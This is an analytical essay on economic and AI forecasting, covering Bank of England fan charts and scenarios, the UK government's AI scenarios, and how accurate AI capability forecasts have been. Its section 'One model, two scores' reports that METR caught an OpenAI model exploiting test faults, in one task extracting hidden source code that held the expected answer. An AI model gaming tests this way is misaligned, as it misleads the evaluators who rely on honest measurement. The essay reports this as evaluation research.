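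In *The Bernanke Review*, published by King's College London, Aikman and Barwell gathered 28 responses from economists who follow the Bank. Their opinions of the fan chart were mixed. Aikman, a former Bank economist, valued it because outsiders can check over a long period whether outcomes match the stated probabilities. Nobody could have run the 2005 test if the committee had only described the risks as "high" or "on the upside".

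Kate Barker, who sat on the committee from 2001 to 2010, was more sympathetic to Bernanke. She recalled widening the fans during the financial crisis, but said it never seemed appropriate to declare the future less uncertain than usual. Britton and colleagues had warned in 1998 that forecasters are always tempted to think the present unusually uncertain. If the committee only ever widens the fans, its adjustments introduce a bias. Barker also thought the fans lumped different kinds of uncertainty together, and that very wide ones could make the Bank look as if it did not know what it was doing. She concluded that the existing charts had probably outlived their usefulness, though a redesigned fan could still show how known shocks might work through the economy.

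Richard Barwell, an economist at BNP Paribas Asset Management, defended the mean. He argued that a committee that cares about all possible outcomes should set interest rates with the probability-weighted average in mind, and that it cannot work out that average from the most likely path and a few words about risk. In the invented example above, the mean was 0.6 points above the mode. "Risks on the upside" would describe a gap of 0.1 points equally well, but the two gaps could require different interest rates. Barwell accepted that the mean is extremely hard to estimate, and thought the Bank should put more effort into it.

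He is persuasive about what policymakers need, but he does not answer Bernanke's complaint about where the numbers came from. Until someone finds a better way to set the skew, the Bank could publish bands based on past errors and show the committee's adjustment separately. Readers could then test whether the adjustment improved the forecast.

### How readers respond

Taylor's claim about credibility draws on experiments that McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) report in *Anchors aweigh?* They first showed 300 members of the British public and 75 experts the same kind of inflation forecast in several formats. When shown a single line with no bands, half of the public participants thought there was little uncertainty, although the chart contained no information about it. When shown a fan chart, half of the public participants and about 80 per cent of the experts could correctly read the chance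 of inflation falling in a given range.

In the public group, dials resembling speedometers scored slightly higher than fan charts for overall accuracy, but both groups found the dials hardest to understand. The researchers rated the fan chart best because it did well on both accuracy and ease of understanding. Even so, half of the public group failed to read a basic probability from it.

The second experiment, with 1,600 observations, tracked people's expectations before and after a central bank's forecast missed. Participants saw past inflation and made their own forecasts. They then saw the central bank's forecast, as either a line or a fan, and could revise their own. Next they learned that the central bank had missed, and finally they saw its updated forecast.

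Before inflation missed its forecast, the inflation expectations of people who had seen a fan chart were about 0.03 percentage points further from the central bank's two-year forecast than those of people who had seen a line. This fits an earlier laboratory experiment in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (Rholes and Petersen, 2020), where precise projections guided expectations better. After a large, unexpected rise took inflation off its forecast path, however, the expectations of people who had seen a fan chart stayed 0.25 points closer to the best available forecast.

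McMahon and colleagues describe the fan as an insurance policy for the central bank's reputation. But averaged over misses of every kind, the fan made no significant difference. It protected the bank's reputation only among people who had seen the worst misses, and even among them the effect was no longer clear after the updated forecast.

The fan charts did less to reduce overconfidence. The researchers asked participants for a range that would almost certainly include the true inflation rate. Between 65 and 75 per cent gave a range narrower than the interquartile range of past inflation, which covers only the middle half of past outcomes. Fans showing 90 per cent of the distribution widened people's ranges by about 0.12 percentage points, while fans showing 70 per cent had little consistent effect. A central bank that wants people to take uncertainty seriously should therefore draw the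 outer bands, but it should not expect the chart to remove most of the overconfidence.

Trusting the central bank was also safer in the experiment than it is in practice, because the bank's forecasts were the best possible by design. Participants were right to stay close to them. The Bank of England overestimated unemployment for most of a decade, and a household that kept trusting its forecasts after every miss would have been worse informed than one that grew sceptical.

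## Can scenarios replace a central forecast?

A fan chart shows how far a forecast might miss, but not what could cause the miss. To build a scenario, forecasters start from a cause, such as a jump in oil prices, and work out what would follow. They usually publish scenarios alongside a central forecast, but in April 2026 the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April set out Scenarios A, B and C and called none of them central, because inflation after the third quarter depended largely on how long a disruption to energy supplies lasted. Conflict in the Middle East had pushed the price of oil from $64 a barrel before the Bank's February report to about $100 in April. In February the Bank had expected inflation to fall to 2.0 per cent by the third quarter, but in April it expected 3.3 per cent.

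Taylor could recall only one precedent, from May 2020, when the Bank replaced its central projection with a single "illustrative scenario" of the pandemic. Unlike any of the April scenarios, that one was still the committee's best guess.

### What varied between the scenarios

The scenarios differed mainly in energy prices and second-round effects. These effects occur when workers win higher wages to cover their bills and firms raise prices to protect their profits, so inflation outlasts the original shock.

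| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price per barrel, peak | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price per barrel, mid-2029 | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Inflation, peak | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation, mid-2028 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Inflation, mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Unemployment, peak | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.7% |

In Scenario A, energy prices follow the futures markets, where traders agree prices for later delivery. In Scenario B, they do so for six months and then fall more slowly than in Scenario A. In Scenario C, they rise much further and stay high for longer. Bank staff also assumed that households in Scenario A save more than they normally would after such a shock, which weakens demand and helps to prevent second-round effects.

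In all three scenarios, staff assumed that Bank Rate would follow the path financial markets expected, peaking at 4.2 per cent in 2027. In Scenario C, that path is too low to bring inflation back to 2 per cent within three years. When staff let Bank Rate respond, it rose to about 5.25 per cent by early 2027, and inflation fell faster but the economy was weaker. The published Scenario C therefore shows what would happen if energy prices soared and the Bank didn't raise rates enough in response.

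### Three combinations out of nine

Three paths for energy prices and three strengths of second-round effect make nine combinations. The Bank published three of them, each pairing a different energy path with a different strength of effect.

| | No second-round effects | Usual second-round effects | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures prices | A | T | |
| More persistent energy shock | | B | M |
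| Much larger energy shock | | | C |

In a speech in June, Taylor added Scenario T, for "traditional", which combines the assumptions the Bank would normally have used for its central forecast. His colleague Megan Greene came up with Scenario M to show what would happen if a moderate energy shock had a large effect on wages and prices.

The Bank had a reason to pair larger energy shocks with larger second-round effects. Its committee thinks these effects grow with the size and length of the shock, because households and firms pay more attention to inflation when it is high. Combining the largest energy shock with no second-round effects would have seemed far-fetched.

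But readers could not tell how much each assumption contributed to the differences between scenarios. In mid-2027 inflation is 5.6 per cent in Scenario C and 2.9 per cent in Scenario A. Fuel and utility bills directly account for 1.4 points of the 2.7-point gap. The other 1.3 points combine more expensive imports, firms' own energy costs and pressure on wages. A reader who expected soaring energy prices but little pressure on wages could not subtract the wage effect.

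Taylor filled in the six missing combinations with rough calculations. Energy prices caused most of the variation in the first year, while second-round effects mattered mainly in the second and third. Many studies find that a change in interest rates has its greatest effect on inflation after 18 to 24 months, so if the committee waits to see second-round effects in the data, it will respond late.

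### How likely was Scenario C?

The Bank said only that energy prices in Scenario C were in the upper tail of the range implied by options, contracts that traders use to insure against large price movements. Taylor later put them at roughly the 95th percentile, which means traders were pricing in about a one-in-twenty chance of higher prices.

That is not the probability of Scenario C, which also requires strong second-round effects that no market prices. Option prices are also an imperfect guide to the chances of an energy shock, because buyers may pay extra for protection against an outcome they particularly fear. Taylor described Scenarios A and B as reasonably central, but neither he nor the Bank gave them probabilities.

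Committee members still had to decide how much weight to give each scenario when they voted. Suppose a member thinks that Bank Rate should be 3.75 per cent in Scenarios A and B and 5.25 per cent in Scenario C, and votes for the weighted average. If she gives Scenario C a 5 per cent chance, the average is 3.83 per cent, close to April's actual rate of 3.75 per cent. If she gives it a 25 per cent chance, the average is 4.13 per cent, and she would vote for an increase. Real members don't vote by formula, partly because they can change the rate again at the next meeting. But two members who agreed on what each scenario contained could still have voted differently because they disagreed about how likely each one was.

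Eight members voted to hold the rate and one voted to raise it to 4 per cent. Each explained in the published minutes how they had used the scenarios, so readers got nine individual views instead of one collective forecast.

### Why publish scenarios at all?

The strongest evidence for scenarios comes from the Bank's worst forecasting error. Its August 2021 forecast relied on a single path for gas prices, which turned out to be far too low. A scenario with very expensive gas would have given the committee an estimate of how much such prices could raise inflation, and time to think about its response, even though it would not have predicted the invasion of Ukraine.

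Scenarios also have an advantage over the Bank's old fan charts, which Bernanke criticised because the committee did not adjust them consistently with one another. In a scenario, staff have to work out inflation, wages and unemployment together. Scenario C, for example, has both the highest inflation and the highest unemployment, a combination that separate fans for each variable would not show.

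Scenarios can also help the public anticipate policy. The Bank asked market participants what they expected Bank Rate to be at the end of 2026 in each of the three scenarios. According to Taylor, their answers broadly matched how he thought the committee should react. Investors who understand how the Bank would respond to higher energy prices can adjust as soon as those prices change, without waiting for its next forecast.

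### The hidden baseline

Taylor supports scenarios but denies that they can replace a central forecast. "Even if one takes out the central forecast, it is still there," he argued, because economists create a scenario by changing something in a baseline. He expressed this as

*F* = *f*(*D*; *M*)

where *F* is the forecast, *D* is the data fed into it, such as energy prices, and *M* is the model. Each scenario changes *D*, *M* or both from some starting point. If the starting model understates how quickly firms pass on their costs, every scenario built from it is likely to contain the same error.

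This argument proves less than he suggests. Staff need a starting point, but they do not have to believe in it. They could begin with oil futures prices simply because everyone can look them up.

The Bank did have something close to a baseline in April, though. It still published a six-month inflation forecast, which was consistent with Scenarios A and B but not with Scenario C. Staff and Taylor could also produce Scenario T from the Bank's standard assumptions, but the public did not see it until June.

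Taylor's other objection, which he credits to the former committee member Charles Goodhart, is that people shown an odd number of scenarios may take the middle one as the forecast. Scenario B was easy to mistake for the forecast because its inflation rate ended exactly on the Bank's target. Taylor's traditional baseline lay between Scenarios A and B, so anyone who treated B as the forecast would have expected higher inflation than the baseline did. The difference was small, at most half a percentage point in mid-2028, but the mistake would have mattered more if the scenarios had been further apart. Taylor gave no evidence of how many people made it.

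He also warned that if a central bank gives no central view, markets and commentators will supply their own. Households and firms need some idea of the most likely path of inflation to make sense of news about it.

The Bank of England soon returned to a central forecast. By mid-June the outlook for energy prices had improved, and the updated Scenarios A and B were close to each other. The data published with the Bank's July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) include both a central projection and scenarios.

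### What would it mean for a set of scenarios to fail?

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had done much the same in 2020. UK GDP fell by 25 per cent between February and April, and in July the OBR published three scenarios for the recovery. Its *FSR2020 Presentation slides* (2020) summarise them as follows.

| | Fall in GDP in 2020 | GDP regains its pre-pandemic peak | Lasting loss of GDP |
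|---|---|---|---|
| Upside | 10.6% | First quarter of 2021 | None |
| Central | 12.4% | Fourth quarter of 2022 | 3% |
| Downside | 14.3% | Third quarter of 2024 | 6% |

The OBR called the three scenarios illustrative possibilities out of many. Four months later it published a central forecast again, though with more emphasis on scenarios than usual.

In its June 2026 evaluation, the OBR judged that the central scenario had been reasonably accurate about the pandemic's short-term effects. But none of the three scenarios included the inflation that developed as the pandemic ended.

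The OBR says it could not have foreseen the energy shock of 2022. This is a good defence of a forecast but a weaker defence of a set of scenarios, because a scenario can include a rapid rise in prices without anyone having to predict one. The three 2020 scenarios differed in how badly the pandemic damaged output. A Treasury official who tested a spending plan against all of them would have learned how it would perform in a deeper slump and a slower recovery, but not under high inflation.

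A single scenario fails if its conditions arise but the predicted consequences do not follow, not simply because the conditions never arose. For example, if energy prices and household saving matched Scenario A but inflation stayed at 4 per cent, something would be wrong with the Bank's model.

A set of scenarios can also fail by leaving out a development that would have changed the user's decision. The OBR's 2020 scenarios failed in this way for anyone planning the cost of public services.

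It is hard to hold authors to this standard after the event. Scenarios without probabilities cannot be well or badly calibrated, and their authors can always reply that they were only illustrating possibilities. They could make failure easier to recognise by stating in advance the range of outcomes the set is meant to cover, such as inflation between 1 and 6 per cent. They would then be tempted to choose a range so wide that no outcome could fall outside it, but readers could see that it was too wide to be useful.

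### Five futures for AI

The UK government's AI scenarios cover many more uncertainties than the Bank's. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, the Government Office for Science chose six factors that it considered important and highly uncertain. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each factor. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries can build or use the best systems. A high score for security means that AI systems behave as intended and do relatively little harm.

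| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories. If progress slows, AI systems in 2030 outperform humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, and skilled people are still better at open-ended work. If progress continues, AI matches the average human at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. If progress accelerates, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other scores separate scenarios with the same AI capability, such as Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. Unemployment is stable in one and reaches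 recession levels in the other.

Like the Bank, the Government Office for Science published only a few of the possible combinations. When it developed the method in 2023, it had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Its analysts removed those that seemed incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition updates the themes of those five. It has six uncertainties with five possible scores each, so there are now 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

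Progress slows in two of the five scenarios, but that does not imply a 40 per cent chance of a slowdown, because experts chose the scenarios for variety rather than likelihood.

The scenarios also leave out some combinations that matter. Adoption scores 4 or 5 in every scenario where AI is at least as capable as the average human. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, for instance because of legal barriers or public distrust, but none of its scenarios includes this combination. The most capable AI appears only in Take-Off, the scenario with the worst security, so a department can't use that scenario to find out whether its plans would fail because AI was so capable or because it was out of control.

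### Why are there no probabilities?

The Government Office for Science says estimating each scenario's likelihood is outside the scope of its work. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it believes more data or calculation cannot resolve.

The five scenarios also cannot be given probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, because they are not mutually exclusive and the real future is expected to combine elements of several. They leave out any new action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against them. Any probabilities would therefore apply to a world in which ministers take no new action, much as the Congressional Budget Office's projections assume that Congress passes no new laws.

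These are good reasons not to attach probabilities to the five narratives, but they are weaker for the three capability trajectories, which are ordered from slow to fast and overlap much less. Experts could estimate the chance that AI will match the average human at most cognitive tasks by the end of 2030, if someone first decided how to measure it. The office already makes a vaguer judgement of this kind when it says AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030.

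### How the 2023 scenarios aged

The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025.

Events have overtaken "AI Disappoints", the Government Office for Science's most pessimistic scenario for AI progress. In that scenario, AI systems in 2030 struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close human supervision. Investors lose patience in 2025 and cause a brief financial crisis. In fact, outside funding for AI companies more than tripled that year. The Office also cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the length of software task leading models can complete about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

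The account of adoption in "AI Disappoints" has held up better. In the scenario, many companies lack the data and skills to use AI well. Only about a quarter of UK firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. Some organisations could still get the disappointing results the scenario describes, even though the technology itself has not disappointed.

The "AI Wild West" scenario, in which many countries and companies run moderately capable systems, also looks dated. The office gave it a capability score of 3 in the first edition but gives its successor, "Open Frontier", a 1, because it now regards the scenario as a slowdown.

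In a third scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers surprise everyone in the late 2020s with agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. Agents arrived sooner, and the large AI companies led their development. The most advanced scenario, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", has not happened. Some experts consulted in 2023 thought it implausible by 2030. The first edition also treated a runaway cycle of AI improving itself as a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030. In the 2026 edition, rapid self-improvement is part of "Take-Off", one of the five main scenarios.

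The 2023 set of five scenarios included very capable AI, but a department that had treated all five as equally plausible would have prepared too much for slow progress.

The 2026 scenarios may become outdated in the same way. In the one where progress continues as before, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 160 hours, or 3.7 doublings from METR's figure of 12 hours. The office cites an estimate that task length doubles about every seven months. At that rate, AI could complete month-long tasks by spring 2028. But the rise from four minutes to 12 hours implies a doubling about every three months, which would move the date to early 2027.

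This calculation covers only software tasks that AI completes half the time. The office warns that METR's data do not cover messier work, and that it did not extrapolate its own trajectories from any single benchmark. Even so, at least for programming, the trajectory labelled as a continuation could describe AI in 2027 or 2028 better than AI in 2030.

### What can a department decide without probabilities?

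Scenarios are most useful for finding actions that help in every future. The 2023 edition identified three: reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI safely and working with other countries on its governance. Officials can also use scenarios to find the point at which a plan would fail, and to choose what to monitor to notice which future is approaching. None of these uses requires officials to estimate how likely each scenario is.

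Probabilities become necessary when an action is expensive and pays off only in some futures. Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 billion now. It would save £5 billion if AI displaced large numbers of office workers by 2030, and nothing otherwise. If *C* is the cost, *L* is the loss avoided and *p* is the probability of mass displacement, the programme is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *C* / *L*

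In this invented case, the threshold is 20 per cent. A scenario such as Transformation Economy can help officials estimate *L*, but not *p*.

They could instead use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If they run the programme and the displacement never happens, they have wasted £1 billion. If they do not run it and the displacement happens, they are £4 billion worse off than they could have been. Under this rule, they would run the programme whether the chance of displacement is 50 per cent or 1 per cent. If they removed the scenarios with mass displacement, they would save the money instead, so the choice of scenarios in effect determines the decision.

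The Department of Health and Social Care made such a choice when it assumed high AI capability and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It reasoned that the important question for the health service was how the UK would use advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. Given the speed of progress, that was sensible. But the two dropped scenarios also had the lowest adoption, and in both, public attitudes hold back some uses of AI in healthcare. The department kept adoption as an uncertainty in its analysis, so it could have reintroduced slow adoption there. If it did not, it tested its plans only against futures in which AI spreads quickly.

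Rough probabilities would help with decisions like the retraining programme, because officials only need to know whether the chance of mass displacement is likely to be above or below 20 per cent. If expert estimates ranged from 30 to 70 per cent, the programme would be worthwhile despite the wide disagreement. If they ranged from 5 to 50 per cent, the decision would depend on which experts officials believed. Taylor has suggested that the Bank could support its scenarios with similar guidance on probabilities.

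Readers might remember the numbers and ignore the scenarios. For energy prices, the Bank could at least consult the options market. There is no such market for AI capability, so the government would have to rely on forecasters' judgement.

Scenarios without probabilities are less of a problem when a decision is easy to reverse. The Bank's committee can hold interest rates, watch energy prices and vote again at its next meeting. But a health department that commissions a hospital designed for a particular number of staff is committed to that guess for decades.

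How often scenarios are updated also matters. The Bank revised Scenarios A and B within two months, whereas the UK's two sets of AI scenarios are dated almost two and a half years apart. Taylor recommends the European Central Bank's practice of keeping a library of scenarios and reviewing it continuously, so that policymakers can use one quickly when a new risk appears.

### Scenario rules in budgeting

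The law has required some governments to look beyond a central forecast. The European Union's 2011 directive on national budgetary frameworks required member states to examine how their main budget figures would change under different assumptions about growth and interest rates, and to use the reliability of their past forecasts as a guide in choosing the range of those assumptions. A finance ministry whose growth forecasts had often been off by 2 percentage points could not properly test its budget against an error of only half a point.

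The UK's OBR includes scenarios, fan charts and tests of how sensitive the forecast is to particular assumptions in every *Economic and fiscal outlook*. It considers this analysis at least as important to policymakers as the central forecast. The law also requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, and in 2026 it assessed its pandemic scenarios as well. The Government Office for Science lists how its new AI scenarios differ from the old ones, which is useful but doesn't evaluate the old ones.

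Scenarios have much less influence than the central forecast on whether a British government is judged to be on course to meet its fiscal rules. The Office for Budget Responsibility bases that judgement on its central forecast, so a government can pass even if a scenario shows it missing its budget target.

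## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

AI forecasters have tracked their accuracy for only a few years. Their forecasts have more often been too low than too high, but the tests are few and overlapping, and some of the outcomes are disputed.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) and experts in the relevant fields predicted AI progress, among other things. The institute scored the results in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. A survey that began in late 2024 produced better forecasts of AI test scores, but they covered a shorter period.

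### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, analysed the answers from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group expected fast progress, with half predicting that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

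Five questions were about benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. The forecast in the table is the median of all respondents' answers. A negative error means the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outturn | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
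| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |

Two scores jumped while the survey was open because OpenAI announced a new model, o3. About two-thirds of respondents answered after the announcement, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so they had better information than the rest.

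On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average absolute error was 10 points. Assuming no change from o3's scores would have produced an error of 30 points. A simple extrapolation of past scores, the kind of check the Bank of England applies to its own forecasts, would be harder to beat. Epoch AI thinks the respondents' Cybench forecasts were wrong partly because some of them didn't extrapolate, and partly because they expected AI companies not to disclose high hacking scores.

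The actual results are less certain than they appear in the table. Epoch AI first recorded a score of 66.3 per cent for OSWorld, then raised it after publishing its analysis, which doubled the forecast error. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Other leading models might have scored higher.

Respondents did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true combined figure for the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have taken $6.4 billion to about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline explains roughly 40 per cent of the error.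 The rest came from growth that was faster than almost anyone expected.

They also overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did.

In the remaining questions, respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could score that forecast.

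The Brier score, a common way to score probabilities, is the average squared gap between each probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. For these three events, the score is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or 0.26. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Three events are far too few to show that the respondents lacked skill at judging risk, but these results provide no evidence of such skill.

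### How METR measures a time horizon

Many later forecasts concern what METR calls the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR gives models more than a hundred software tasks and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks. As explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a curve to each model's results. The curve can be written as

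P(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

where P(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80 per cent horizon, which some forecasters prefer, is *h* / 4^(1/β). If β were 1 (an invented value), a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time.

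The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Models usually work for much less time than that, since they are several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and need no knowledge of a particular company. METR has found that models do worse on messier work, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a day and a half.

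AI time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and faster after that. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Extrapolating the whole trend thus relies partly on growth that required little improvement in the models.

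The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, allows for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### AI 2027 and its two trajectories

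*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over all coding by the start of 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The forecasters included many dated figures so that they could check them later. The project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), where a score of 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

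The forecasters' overall score for 2025 was about 0.65. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench, where the scenario projected that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The forecasters also thought that most of their descriptions of events were on schedule, though statements such as "agents are impressive but unreliable" are easier to satisfy than numerical predictions.

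The 0.65 figure depends on how one weights the predictions. The forecasters averaged over categories such as revenue and coding because seven of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. Giving each prediction equal weight instead produces a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

They reported that METR's 80 per cent time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind *AI 2027*, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on their published graph. The graph contained an error and showed faster growth than the model implied.

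The choice between the two changes the projected date by about a year. In April 2025, the scenario's automation of coding was about 21 months away. It would take 20 months at 1.04 times the expected pace, arriving around the end of 2026, and 32 months at 0.66 times, arriving around the end of 2027.

Both scores are legitimate. The corrected trajectory should be used to judge whether the forecasters' model works, and the graph to judge whether readers were misled, because the graph is what they saw. If the forecasters had quietly replaced the graph, their forecast would have appeared to be on track and nobody could have found the 0.66. A public body that publishes capability projections therefore needs to keep every dated edition, along with the code that produced it and a note of any correction.

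Scoring a scenario as if it were a central forecast can also mislead. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), *AI 2027* described its forecasters' single most likely path, which was faster than their median, so they would have expected progress to fall behind it more often than not. Todd also cites a later update in which the pace of progress had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's.

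### Ajeya Cotra's 24 hours

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had come third in the survey for 2025, though she overestimated most of the benchmark results and, like nearly everyone, badly underestimated revenue. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

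When Cotra made her forecast, the record time horizon was about five hours. She started from a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year, then raised her forecast slightly because recent growth had been faster. She later calculated what different periods of past data would have implied.

| Data used | Doubling time | Implied horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
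| Since 2024 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

All three projections assume exponential growth from the same starting point, yet the highest is more than three times the lowest.

Within weeks, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. METR had estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 after finding a mistake in its calculations. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that models' time horizons would pass 100 hours by December if anyone could still measure them.

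The evidence for that revision was thin. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The model solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six attempts, which left few tasks it could not do. Cotra knew this and said she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She was also impressed by reports of AI agents writing whole web browsers and compilers, the programs that turn code into something a computer can run.

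METR then replaced the task set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the record would be about 35 hours by the end of December, well within Cotra's January range and far below her February guess.

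The new figure is not comparable with the one that led her to revise her January forecast, although it makes that forecast look right and the revision look like a mistake. If horizons had grown from 12 hours in February at METR's own rate, they would have reached about 68 hours by November. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, they would have reached 30. Either Opus 4.6 was less capable than the central estimate suggested, or the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks that take people equally long, or both.

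To settle this, METR would need to compare the same models on both sets of tasks. It did something like this in January 2026, when it moved to a slightly larger set and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Comparing results across the latest change is harder because the old tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours on them was unreliable. The OBR faces a milder version of this problem when statisticians change what counts as the public sector.

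### One model, two scores

Even when the tasks stay the same, the result can depend on how the testers run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of small interactive puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup in November 2026 and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). An earlier version of the model had already scored 99.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

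Suppose a forecaster had predicted that the best OpenAI model would score 85 per cent. Her error would have been +15 points on the standard setup and −15 on the adapted one. Unless she had named the setup in advance, nobody could say whether she had been too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The standard setup treats all models alike, which is necessary for comparing them. The adapted setup shows what a model can do with tools that engineers have prepared for it. A government worried about misuse should care about that, because a determined user would prepare such tools too.

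Cheating is another source of dispute. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted such attempts. A model that gets the right answer by breaking the rules has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure, but it has shown another skill that is relevant to safety officials.

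### Better scores than work

Some critics think these measurements are a poor guide to performance on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

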